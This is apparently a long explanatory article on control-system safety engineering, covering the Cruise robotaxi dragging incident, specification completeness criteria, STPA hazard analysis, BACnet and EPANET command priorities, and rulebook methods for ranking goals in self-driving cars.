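Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, according to the engineering report quoted by The Autopian. The car misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which its response was to pull over. Cruise says a map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this and tried to move further over.

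In Koopman's timeline, the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started to move again under the rule a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging her. It stopped for good at 8.8 seconds, after it detected that a wheel was slipping against her legs. If it hadn't detected the slipping, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

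Correct classification would have kept the car still under its existing rules. Rules that required more evidence before moving could also have kept it still, even with the same poor view. The car had tracked a nearby pedestrian until a fraction of a second before the impact, lost her and then hit an object it could not identify. Koopman argues that, after this, the car should not have moved without at least an override from the remote staff. More generally, he thinks the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, should be clear before it moves.

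The car's software already contained a cautious rule of this kind for braking. It made an emergency stop for the unidentified object because the object might have been a person. Once the car had stopped, nothing carried that caution over to the decision to move. (Koopman also faults its behaviour before the collision. He reports that it could have avoided hitting her altogether if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.)

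"If in doubt, stay still" would not have been enough, because a controller applies such a rule only when it registers doubt, and it can make a wrong classification with high confidence. A safer rule would depend on an event that the car can detect more reliably, such as "after hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until a remote operator has looked". In San Francisco, waiting a few seconds would have given the staff time to connect. They reported seeing a person "flung onto hood of AV" in the video they received.

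### The cost of staying still

A simple calculation shows why a small doubt should be enough. Let p be the probability that somebody is trapped, H the harm of moving if somebody is, and S the harm of staying if nobody is. Staying still is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)S, that is, when

p > S / (S + H)

Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay still whenever the probability that moving would drag someone is above about 0.1 percent. After a collision with an unidentified object that might be a person, the probability is surely higher than that. If another vehicle has just bumped the car gently from behind and every nearby pedestrian is in view, the probability may be lower, and pulling over makes sense.

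The answer changes if staying still is also dangerous. A car on a railway crossing or next to a fire may do nearly as much harm by waiting as by moving. If S is half of H, the threshold rises to one in three. A rule to stay still after every collision would leave out this danger, just as the old rule left out the possibility of a trapped person.

Cruise updated the software of the collision subsystem in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. The company stated that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Its recall notice doesn't specify whether the update made the subsystem better at classifying impacts, more cautious in choosing a response, or both. The two changes could perform very differently in the next unusual collision. Better recognition of a person low on the ground would not necessarily help with a cyclist caught under the rear axle. A more cautious response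 might help in both cases, but it might also block more traffic.

There is little evidence from the road about which remedy would have been better. Cruise estimated that, before the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive a very long way to show that the update had reduced such a low rate, although unnecessary stops would presumably appear much sooner. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, reports that Cruise had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025.

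Earlier incidents suggest what problems extra caution might cause. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders, and he cites an August 2023 news report of a long line of them stopped and clogging streets in San Francisco's North Beach. He still considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified after a collision. The wait stays brief only if the connection works and someone is free to answer, and a network failure could hold many cars at once, as the frequency drop did with the trains. The rule would therefore also need a reset condition that states what the car does if nobody answers.

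## Finding missing constraints before a system runs

Siemens changed its train software after 22 trains locked themselves, and Cruise changed its collision software after a taxi dragged a pedestrian. Engineers can also search for missing constraints before a system runs. They can check the specification against a fixed list of questions or carry out a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Both methods take skilled people a lot of time, so their value depends partly on how many failures start in the specification.

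### Where the errors come from

HSE, the British safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentage of incidents for each cause, and the number of incidents can be calculated from these.

| Stage where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
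| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 of the 34 incidents, then, the primary cause was present before the system went into service.

The sample is so small that, even if HSE had drawn it at random, the true share of specification errors could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30 and 60 percent. It probably wasn't random. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet meant to raise awareness, and its case studies show obvious, preventable defects, so the selection favours incidents with a clear lesson. The incidents are also more than thirty years old, because the 2003 edition kept the 1995 edition's analysis unchanged. HSE maintains that the findings still apply.

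Giving each incident a single primary cause also takes judgment. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) outlined a project to prepare a larger successor to the study. They noted that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both have a valid view. At Warsaw, for example, one analyst might blame the crew's speed and another the braking logic.

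A second study, by Robyn Lutz in 1993, examined 387 software errors that testers caught before the launch of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The blogger acolyer (2017) summarises it in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each of these, she traced the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it and the weakness in the process that had made the mistake likely.

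About half of the safety-related faults were functions that the software performed wrongly. The main human mistake behind these faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause, the requirement was missing. Wrong values for limits were especially dangerous, and 73 percent of those errors were safety-related. Rule 2's limit of 100 m³ in the water tower is a similar fault. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

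HSE counted gaps that had already led to an incident, while Lutz counted gaps that testing had exposed on two spacecraft from one laboratory. Both may undercount omissions, because neither study includes missing requirements that no test or accident revealed. Still, despite their different methods, both studies found the specification to be a leading source of dangerous errors. That is a good reason to check it, even if neither study supports a precise percentage for today's systems.

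### Questions to ask of a rule set

In the 1980s, Matthew Jaffe, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, and the computer scientist Nancy Leveson began to work out what a complete specification has to contain. They presented the theory in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989). *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) then gave criteria for finding errors in specifications. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) reports that the original 26 criteria had grown to about 60.

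The basic test is logical. Every rule has a trigger, the condition under which it acts, and the triggers together must cover everything that can happen:

trigger 1 or trigger 2 or … or trigger n = always true

If one rule applies when a reading is above 5, another must cover readings of 5 or less. A third must cover missing readings, which are easier to forget.

A careless author can easily write rules that cover every case, such as "If power is cheap, pump; otherwise, don't." The ICI reactor's rule also covered every fault, because the computer responded to any of them by freezing the controls. Jaffe and Leveson therefore want authors to write down what they assume about each input, such as its range, its timing and how often it can arrive. Each assumption then needs a second rule for when it is false.

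The table lists some of the main criteria as questions. The last example is from the trains around London, and the others are from Jaffe and Leveson.

| Question | What happened without a good answer |
|---|---|
| What does the controller do with a reading outside the expected range? | A computer suppressed extreme ozone readings from the South Pole as errors, and the hole in the ozone layer escaped notice for six years. |
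| What may have happened while the controller was off? | A computer was counting the turns of a pump that fed a reactor when staff took it off line. It later resumed the old count, and the reactor received too much. |
| How long does a command stay valid? | Someone pressed the switch to close a bomber's weapons bay door while a mechanical device blocked it. Hours later, staff removed the device and the door closed unexpectedly. |
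| What if inputs arrive faster than the system can handle them? | An Australian bank's central computer could not keep up, and its cash machines paid out whether or not customers had the money. |
| What if a command has no visible effect? | A broken thermometer in a steel furnace kept reading zero. The controller kept the heat at full power, and after four hours the furnace had burned itself out. |
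| How does the controller get back to normal? | Twenty-two trains stayed locked after the supply frequency had recovered. |

The answers have to be precise about time. "If there is no input for 10 seconds, sound the alarm" is incomplete because it doesn't specify when the 10 seconds start. A return to normal also needs a minimum delay, because otherwise a controller that has just left an overloaded state may encounter the same overload immediately and switch back and forth.

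Jaffe and Leveson also recommend tracing every path from one state to another. If every path out of a state depends on the same input, the system gets stuck there whenever that input fails to arrive. For the trains with the newer software, that input had to come from a technician with a laptop. Paths to a dangerous command, however, should all depend on the same input. For example, every path to a weapon's launch command should require authorisation.

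*Whence formulae?*, a set of University of Washington teaching slides, includes a criterion that can point to a goal the rules leave out: "All information from sensors should be used". The 2010 sell program must have had access to market prices, but its rule did not use them. The Spanish plants on a fixed power factor measured the grid's voltage for overvoltage protection, but their rule for reactive power did not use the measurement. In both cases, a reviewer who asked why would have come close to finding the missing constraint.

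The questions also reveal other gaps in the water tower's two rules. If the controller restarts during the expensive hours with 120 m³ in the tower, the pump should be on if the volume was rising from 100 m³ and off if it was falling. Rule 2 doesn't specify what to do when the controller has no record of which was happening. If the gauge sticks at 90 m³, the pump runs without stopping and the tower overflows in less than five hours. A rule that checked whether the reading rises while the pump runs would catch this, and the same check would have saved the furnace.

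None of these questions would reveal that the fire reserve is missing. Jaffe and Leveson limit their method to *internal completeness*, which covers what follows from information already in the specification. Any other need has to be learned from another source. For example, nobody can tell from an autopilot's specification alone whether the autopilot was supposed to control the throttle. Likewise, the tower's rules could pass every internal check without including a fire reserve.

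Leveson reports that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported the criteria. Engineers had turned them into checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of the space station, among other uses. They said the criteria were very useful for finding important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist. These reports are encouraging, but Leveson helped write the criteria. Jaffe and Leveson call a complete specification "large, tedious, and unwieldy" and suggest using hazard analysis to decide which parts are worth the effort.

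### The four steps of STPA

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. It treats accidents as control problems, so analysts look for harm in the commands a controller gives or fails to give, whether or not any part is broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, which the water tower can illustrate.

**Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides, defines a loss as anything unacceptable, including property damage or mission failure. For the tower, one loss is a building burning down because the hydrants run dry. The hazard that could lead to it, H-1, is the tower holding less than 300 m³ of water. Another hazard, H-2, is the tower overflowing.

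**Model the control structure.** The analysts diagram which parts of the system command others and what information they get back. Here the controller commands the pump, the gauge reports the volume and a clock indicates the price of power. The town and the fire service both take water from the tower. The diagram shows that the fire service depends on the tower but has no way to affect the pump.

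**Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The tower's controller has one command, "run the pump", which lasts until the controller ends it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not run the pump when the volume has fallen to 300 m³ (H-1) | Yes, from 17:40 every day |
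| Given | The controller runs the pump when the tower is full (H-2) | Only if the gauge is wrong |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller starts the pump long after the volume has fallen below 300 m³ (H-1) | Yes, at 21:00 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops the pump before the volume is back to 300 m³ (H-1) | Yes, at about 21:16 |

The first row shows that the rules omit the fire reserve, because at 17:40 the tower needs a command that neither rule contains. The rows for a late start and an early stop show the same omission. The early-stop row also shows that the corrected rules must keep the pump running until the reserve is restored.

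The analysts write each unsafe action in a fixed form that states the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the situation, so the action is easy to turn into a constraint. The MIT slides use the example of a chemical reactor in which a catalyst starts a heat-producing reaction and water carries the heat away. The unsafe action "computer closes water valve while catalyst valve open" becomes the constraint "computer must not close water valve while catalyst valve open". For the tower, the first row becomes "the controller must run the pump whenever the volume is at or below 300 m³, whatever power costs".

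The slides recommend labelling each constraint with the hazard it prevents. The label can protect the constraint when people change the system after commissioning. Such changes were the second most common primary cause of incidents in HSE's sample. A manager who wants to save money by lowering the 300 to 250 would see "H-1" next to the number and could look up the reason for it.

**Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts work out how each unsafe action could still occur. A controller acts on its *process model*, its internal picture of the equipment, which may be wrong. Even with the new constraint, a gauge that reads 100 m³ too high would keep the pump off until only 200 m³ remained. The controller might also give the right command but the pump might not run, because its motor has no power or another controller has shut it down to avoid a peak charge. These scenarios lead to further requirements,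 such as a second gauge or an alarm when the volume doesn't rise.

The new constraints can conflict. If the pump's motor overheats while the volume is below 300 m³, one constraint may require the pump to stop and another may require it to run. People can use STPA to find this conflict, but they still have to decide which constraint takes priority.

### What older methods would find

Engineers used other forms of hazard analysis long before STPA. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. A *fault tree* traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

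Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, list FMEA for failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and fault trees, STPA and several other methods for cases that are both unreliable and unsafe. They list only STPA for cases that are unsafe even though nothing is unreliable.

The slides' main example is a spacecraft lander whose software was designed to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. Engineers had started the software earlier than planned in order to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Its condition for detecting a landing was too loose, unlike the A320's at Warsaw, which was too strict.

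An FMEA of the water tower would find the stuck gauge, the broken pump and perhaps a slow clock. As INCOSE's division implies, it would probably miss the fire reserve, because every part of the tower works properly every evening. A fault tree, however, could find the reserve. If the analyst starts from the event "less than 300 m³ in the tower", the possible causes include a broken pump, a leak and a controller that keeps the pump off, and the last of these leads to Rule 2. The slides therefore separate the methods too sharply, at least for a system this small. In a larger system, checking every command against STPA's four types of unsafe control action may help analysts notice such a branch, but a diagram of what each method covers can't show how often that happens.

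A fair comparison would give separate teams the same system, documents and amount of time, and train each team in only one method. Independent judges who did not know which method each team had used would then count the real hazards it found and missed. If a team applies STPA to a system that others have already studied, it may find more hazards just because the system got a second look. The raw number of findings would also be a poor measure, because the tower's table lists the same missing reserve three times and a fault tree might list it once.

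Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes missing design requirements among the problems that STPA can help to anticipate, and the worked example of the tower supports this. But Thomas co-wrote the handbook and teaches the method, so his description of its strengths is not independent evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

### If nobody thinks of a fire

The analysts found the reserve requirement using STPA because they had already included the 300 m³ figure in the first step. If they had written the hazard as "the tower runs dry", they would have filled in the same table with a lower limit, found that Rule 2 starts the pump at 100 m³, and approved the rule. A fair objection to STPA is that it still depends on people to imagine what could go wrong.

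A more formal procedure may leave less to imagination. The MIT slides suggest listing every combination of the conditions that a controller distinguishes and marking the hazardous ones. The tower's controller distinguishes two prices of power and four ranges of volume (up to 100 m³, 100 to 150, 150 to full, and full), which gives eight combinations. In one of them, power is expensive, the volume is between 150 m³ and full, and the pump is off. An analyst who has to mark this row as safe or hazardous must at least consider whether 151 m³ is enough, and for what. This is a useful prompt, but the row doesn't mention fire. Somebody would have to think of adding "fire or no fire" as a condition, which would double the list to 16 rows.

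*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal way to build loss scenarios in the last step of STPA. Thomas designed it partly for beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) reports eight years of testing, with nuclear power among the examples. A fixed structure probably helps people search more thoroughly once they have listed the hazards. For the tower, though, the decisive omission would come in the first step, when analysts list those hazards.

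A diagram can make an omission harder to notice. Leveson describes experiments in which people solved problems better with no representation than with an incomplete one. In a study by Fischhoff that used fault trees, both novices and experts failed to consider causes that the diagram left out, although the experts could be expected to know about them. He called the effect "out of sight, out of mind". An STPA control structure that leaves out the fire service could have the same effect. To reduce this risk, analysts can ask everyone who depends on the system, including the fire service, to list unacceptable losses before anybody draws the diagram.

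Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for complex systems after deployment, especially in spacecraft and other critical equipment. Moving a system can also expose missing requirements. When British air traffic controllers adopted American software, Jaffe and Leveson report, the computer folded its map of Britain in two at Greenwich because the designers had not allowed for zero longitude. An analysis for the original site would have had no reason to include that case, so engineers need to repeat the search for missing constraints whenever they move or change a system.

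### Language models as assistants

Large language models could help with both the tedious and the imaginative work in STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that uses language models to carry out parts of the analysis, which they describe in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and report that it was highly accurate and saved engineers time.

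High accuracy on such a test would show that a model can do routine parts of the work, but not necessarily that it can find what people miss. If the human analysis is the answer key, a model loses no marks for repeating a human omission and may lose marks for correctly adding the missing hazard.

The smart-home test of SHACR gives a better idea of what affects a language model's performance, although it involved rule conflicts and not STPA. The model found far more conflicts once it had a graph of the home's physical links, which suggests that a model doing hazard analysis needs the control structure and the surroundings as well as the rules. The model also raised some false alarms, and in a large plant somebody would have to read and reject each one.

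For the tower, a model might be most useful in the first step, when engineers list the losses. Manuals on water supply cover fire storage in detail, so a model trained on them would probably suggest it if asked what a water tower is for. But those manuals wouldn't include the 300 m³ that this fire service needs, and the model might miss needs that exist only in this town. Engineers could therefore use the model to add to the list, but they shouldn't assume the list is complete when the model produces no more suggestions.

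Someone also has to check the model's analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a self-validating hazard analysis done by a language model. Self-checking may catch contradictions and skipped steps, but it is probably worse at catching missing constraints, because a model that missed the fire service the first time may miss it again. A more demanding test would be to give a model the specification of a system that later failed, as written before the failure, and see whether it finds the gap. Famous accidents would be poor test cases, because the investigation reports may be in the model's training data. Engineers would need recent or unpublished incidents, which companies are often reluctant to share.

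## Ways to write priorities into a controller

After engineers find that the fire reserve matters more than the electricity bill, they still have to write that priority in a form the controller can use. They can give each command a priority number, give each goal a weight, rank all the goals strictly, or rank only some of them.

Priority numbers determine which command reaches the pump. The other three methods compare the predicted results of each option. A simple rule-based controller can't make these predictions, but engineers can make them at the design stage and use the comparison to choose the rules, such as the volume at which the pump starts.

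### Numbered slots

In a large building, a timetable, a caretaker and a smoke alarm may all send commands to the same fan. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, gives the fan a list of 16 slots, one for each level of priority. Level 1 is the highest, and the fan follows the command in the highest slot that isn't empty, according to OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization*. Chipkin's *BACnet*, a help page from an equipment supplier, lists the levels that have a set use:

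| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on/off time |
| 8 | Manual operator |

The other levels are free for any use. A command with no stated level goes to level 16, the lowest, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains.

Suppose the timetable turns the fan on at level 16, the caretaker turns it off at level 8, and the smoke alarm turns it on at level 2. The fan runs until the alarm ends and the alarm system releases its slot by writing an empty value, NULL. The fan then stops, because the caretaker's command is still in slot 8. Once the caretaker releases that slot too, the timetable controls the fan again. If all 16 slots are empty, the fan uses a preset default value.

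If the caretaker forgets to release slot 8, the fan stays off whatever the timetable commands. The forgotten command acts as a latch, like the locks on the trains around London. It may go unnoticed for a long time because nothing has broken and the timetable still looks correct on the screen.

Two senders can also use the same slot. Another help page from Chipkin explains that the last command then overwrites the earlier one, and the first release clears the slot for both. If two technicians have each turned the fan off at level 8, the fan may start when the first one finishes and releases the slot, while the other is still working on it. Giving every sender its own level would prevent this, but a large building can easily have more senders than free levels.

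Products also differ in their default levels. In Schneider Electric's controllers, a command without a stated level goes to level 10 instead of 16. It would therefore override a level 16 command sent to the same fan by another maker's program, even though neither programmer chose a priority. Beckhoff's building software presets personal safety at level 1 and plant safety at level 3, which the standard leaves free.

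Some properties have no slots. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that publishes BACnet, says in an official interpretation that the standard once didn't specify how such a property should respond to a release. So an engineer who relies on releases has to check that each device supports them.

### Priority numbers in EPANET

A rule in EPANET can end with a clause such as PRIORITY 5. According to tbn2net, a third-party help site, the software lists the actions of all matching rules at each check and, when two conflict, drops the one with the lower priority. If their priorities are equal, it keeps the action already on the list, so the order of the rules in the file determines which action is taken.

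Higher numbers mean higher priority here, the reverse of BACnet's order. Bentley, which makes water-modelling software, confirms in a support reply that 5 is the highest priority. An engineer used to BACnet who gave the fire reserve priority 1 would put it below every other numbered rule.

EPANET also compares only the commands that match at the same check, and it keeps no record of the ones it overrode. Suppose the water tower's rules are "at or below 300 m³, pump on" with priority 5 and "in expensive hours, pump off" with priority 1. When the volume falls to 300 m³, both rules match and the pump starts. By default, the next check comes six minutes later. The tower then holds about 319 m³, so only the price rule matches and the pump stops. It starts again about every 25 minutes for the rest of the evening. The reserve is nearly always full, but so many starts could wear out the motor.

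A priority that applies only at the moment of a check may end too soon. With slots like BACnet's, a program could make the priority last by writing "on" at level 5 when the volume reaches 300 m³ and releasing the slot at 350 m³. The pump would then run for 16 minutes at a time. But the program needs to release the slot reliably. If it crashed before doing so, an ordinary command at level 16 to stop when full would have no effect, and the tower would overflow in less than four hours.

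### Weights

Both kinds of number rank commands regardless of how much harm each would do. A weighted sum accounts for the amount by adding a cost for each unit of harm. The table compares three invented pumping schedules for the tower. Each schedule's score is its daily cost plus w dollars for every cubic metre missing from the fire reserve, and the lowest score is best.

| Schedule | Cost | Shortfall | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
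|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | 0 m³ | 120 | 120 | **120** |
| B | $90 | 20 m³ | 92 | **110** | 130 |
| C | $60 | 200 m³ | **80** | 260 | 460 |

Schedule A beats B when

120 < 90 + 20w, that is, when w > 1.5

and B beats C when

90 + 20w < 60 + 200w, that is, when w > 1/6.

So the controller selects A if w is above 1.5, B if w is between 1/6 and 1.5, and C if w is below 1/6. An engineer who sets w to 1 because it is a round number has chosen B and given up 20 m³ of the reserve, perhaps without noticing.

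The right weight also depends on the price of power. If that price triples, the schedules cost $360, $270 and $180, and the controller chooses A only if w is above 4.5. A controller with w set to 2 would switch from A to B, even though the town's need for water in a fire hasn't changed.

Some reasonable choices are never selected, whatever the weight. For example, a fourth schedule that costs $110 and falls 15 m³ short beats A only if w is below 2/3 and beats B only if w is above 4. The fire service might accept a shortfall of 15 m³ but not 20, and no value of w can represent that preference. The engineer could add a penalty that jumps at 15 m³, but then the formula would no longer be a simple weighted sum.

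Weights work best when the goals can be traded off at a constant rate, such as electricity and pump wear, which both cost money. They are harder to justify for the fire reserve, because losing the last cubic metres may matter far more than losing the first.

### Strict rankings and tolerances

A strict ranking doesn't require putting a price on the shortfall. If the reserve ranks above cost, the controller compares costs only when two schedules have the same shortfall. It therefore always picks schedule A from the table, whatever power costs.

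A strict ranking has a drawback when a very small improvement in the higher goal is very expensive. Suppose on another day one schedule costs $500 and keeps the whole reserve, while another costs $120 and falls 1 m³ short. The strict ranking selects the $500 schedule. A weighted sum would do the same only if w were above 380. A shortfall of 1 m³ is a thousandth of the tower's volume, and the gauge may not be that accurate, so the town might be paying an extra $380 to correct a measurement error.

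The wording of the top goal also affects how much influence a strict ranking leaves to the lower goals. When the top goal is to avoid a shortfall, many schedules tie at exactly zero, so the controller often chooses between them by cost. If the top goal were "keep as much water as possible", ties would be rare. The controller would keep the tower full all day, and the price of power would hardly ever affect its choice.

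The usual fix is to add a tolerance, so that the controller treats small differences as ties. With a tolerance of 5 m³, it would choose the $120 schedule. But a tolerance can make the controller's choices inconsistent, as three more schedules show.

| Schedule | Cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| P | $120 | 0 m³ |
| Q | $110 | 4 m³ |
| R | $100 | 8 m³ |

If the controller compares two schedules at a time, Q beats P because their shortfalls are within 5 m³ of each other and Q is cheaper. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because P's shortfall is 8 m³ smaller, which is over the 5 m³ limit. These preferences are circular, so the result depends on which pair the controller compares first.

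The controller could instead find the smallest shortfall available, keep every schedule within 5 m³ of it, and choose the cheapest of those. This gives a definite answer, Q. But if P becomes unavailable, the smallest shortfall rises to 4 m³, R comes within the tolerance, and the controller chooses R. The choice between Q and R therefore depends on whether P is available, even though the controller doesn't choose P in either case.

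A fixed limit avoids both problems. The controller ignores the first 5 m³ of any shortfall and counts only the excess, which is zero for P and Q and 3 m³ for R. It picks Q whether or not P is available. But this effectively lowers the reserve from 300 to 295 m³, so an engineer who needs the full 300 would have to write 305 in the rule. The controller would also still accept any loss on its lower priorities to reduce a shortfall from 5.1 to 5 m³.

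### Rulebooks

A strict ranking puts every goal above or below every other, but people often can't say which of two goals matters more. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for such cases, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy.

In a rulebook, a rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome fully complies and rises as the violation gets worse. A speed-limit rule, for example, might measure how long the car was above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to exceed the limit does so as briefly as possible. A rule against collisions might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down. Even if every outcome is terrible, the car has to choose the least terrible one.

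The author then ranks the rules with a *preorder*. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the author can leave them unranked relative to each other. The ranking has to be consistent, so if rule 1 is above rule 2 and rule 2 is above rule 3, rule 1 is also above rule 3.

To compare two outcomes, x and y, the controller checks every rule that x violates more than y does. If, for each of these rules, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does, then x is at least as good as y. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better.

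In a simplified version of an example from Censi and colleagues, a car comes up behind an obstacle in its lane. Three rules apply: don't get blocked, stay in the lane, and keep a safe distance from the obstacle. The first ranks above the other two, which are not ranked against each other. In the table, 1 means a violation.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
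| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squeezing past is better than stopping because it is no worse on any rule and better on one. Crossing the line is also better than stopping because it violates the higher-ranked blockage rule less, even though it violates the lane rule more. Neither way of passing is better than the other, since squeezing past is worse on distance, crossing is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only higher-ranked rule. The rulebook therefore rules out stopping but allows either way of passing.

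Rulebooks include the two previous methods as special cases. If the author ranks every rule above or below every other, the result is a strict ranking. If all the rules have the same rank, the author can combine them into a weighted sum.

### Changing a rulebook

Censi and colleagues define three ways to add detail to a rulebook.

*Priority refinement* ranks two rules that were unranked. When a car passes a stationary vehicle, it crosses the lane line if safe distance ranks above lane keeping, and stays in its lane and passes closer to the vehicle if lane keeping ranks higher. In tests with nuTonomy's planning software, both orders produced the expected paths.

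*Aggregation* combines two rules of equal rank into one measure of violation, which must rise whenever the violation of one rule rises and that of the other doesn't fall. A sum with positive weights meets this condition. The researchers combined a rule against changing lanes near a junction with a rule against sharp turns, and found that changing the weight on turning changed the vehicle's path. Someone must still choose the weights, but they affect only one level of the ranking.

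*Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

The researchers prove that none of the three can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A national regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could add detail without contradicting it.

The proof is less useful when a constraint is missing. If engineers discover years later that a rulebook for the water tower omits the fire reserve, they can't add it at the bottom, because it would then rank below the cost of power. It has to go near the top, and a rule added there can reverse any preference set by the rules below it. Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive" for this reason. The engineers would have to recheck the controller's earlier choices, much as if they had written a new specification.

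### When the outcome is uncertain

The original method compares outcomes that are already known, but a car has to choose before it knows what a pedestrian will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule two more parts. One is a *risk measure*, which turns the range of possible violations into a single number, such as the average or the worst case. The other is a threshold below which the risk is acceptable. The controller then compares options by their excess risk:

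excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

This is the fixed limit from the tower example, applied to risk. Wongpiromsarn proves that it never leads to circular preferences.

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 metres a second towards people on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The probabilities are invented, and they include the chance that a pedestrian takes a slowing car as an invitation to cross. The harm of a collision is measured as the square of the car's speed at impact.

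| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if someone does | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard and stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so the average harm is nearly eight times as high as at full speed. Keeping speed is therefore better than slowing gently if the goal is to minimize average harm, but worse if the goal is to minimize the worst-case harm.

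The rulebook ranks collisions with pedestrians first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, unranked relative to each other. Each of the four options can be the best under this one ranking:

- If a collision risk of 0.1 percent is acceptable, the car keeps its speed, because that violates no other rule.
- If that risk is too high, the car brakes hard, or it moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre.
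- If the collision rule uses the worst case and accepts a harm of 175 but not 225, and the lane rule has no tolerance, the car slows gently.

Even if an author ranks pedestrians first, the risk measure and the thresholds can affect how the car treats them as much as the ranking does. The method does make each choice easier to explain. If a rejected option had less excess risk than the chosen one on one rule, an investigator can point to another rule, not lower in rank, on which the chosen option had less.

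The example also shows how easily a rulebook can omit something. The paper mentions a real incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road. None of the four rules covers collisions with other vehicles, so moving over would score as just as safe even if a car were coming the other way.

### Choosing a plan with a risk-aware rulebook

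The first paper compares options from an existing list. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a way to search for the best plan. The method divides the range of possible plans into boxes and evaluates the plan at the centre of each. It assumes a limit on how quickly risk can change between neighbouring plans, so each evaluation also gives a lower bound on the risk of every other plan in the box. If that bound is already worse than the best plan found so far, the method discards the whole box. It works through the rules from highest priority to lowest, and can stop at any time and report how far from the best its answer might be.

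The first test used a mathematical function whose lowest point is known. With 900 steps, the method gave as tight a guarantee on its answer as the better of two versions of an established search method, and it ruled out bad regions faster than either. A simple grid search found solutions of similar quality but couldn't guarantee how good they were. The test had only one rule, so it didn't measure how well the method handles priorities.

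The second test simulated a car merging between two others on a motorway. Avoiding a collision ranked first, followed by not forcing the car behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The front and rear gaps had equal rank, and the method used the larger of their violations. For comfort, it added the violations for acceleration and for sharp curves. The test ran each plan through the same 200 traffic situations, some with drivers who reacted late or not at all. For collisions, the risk was the average violation in the worst 5 percent of situations, and for braking and gaps it was the average in the worst 10 percent.

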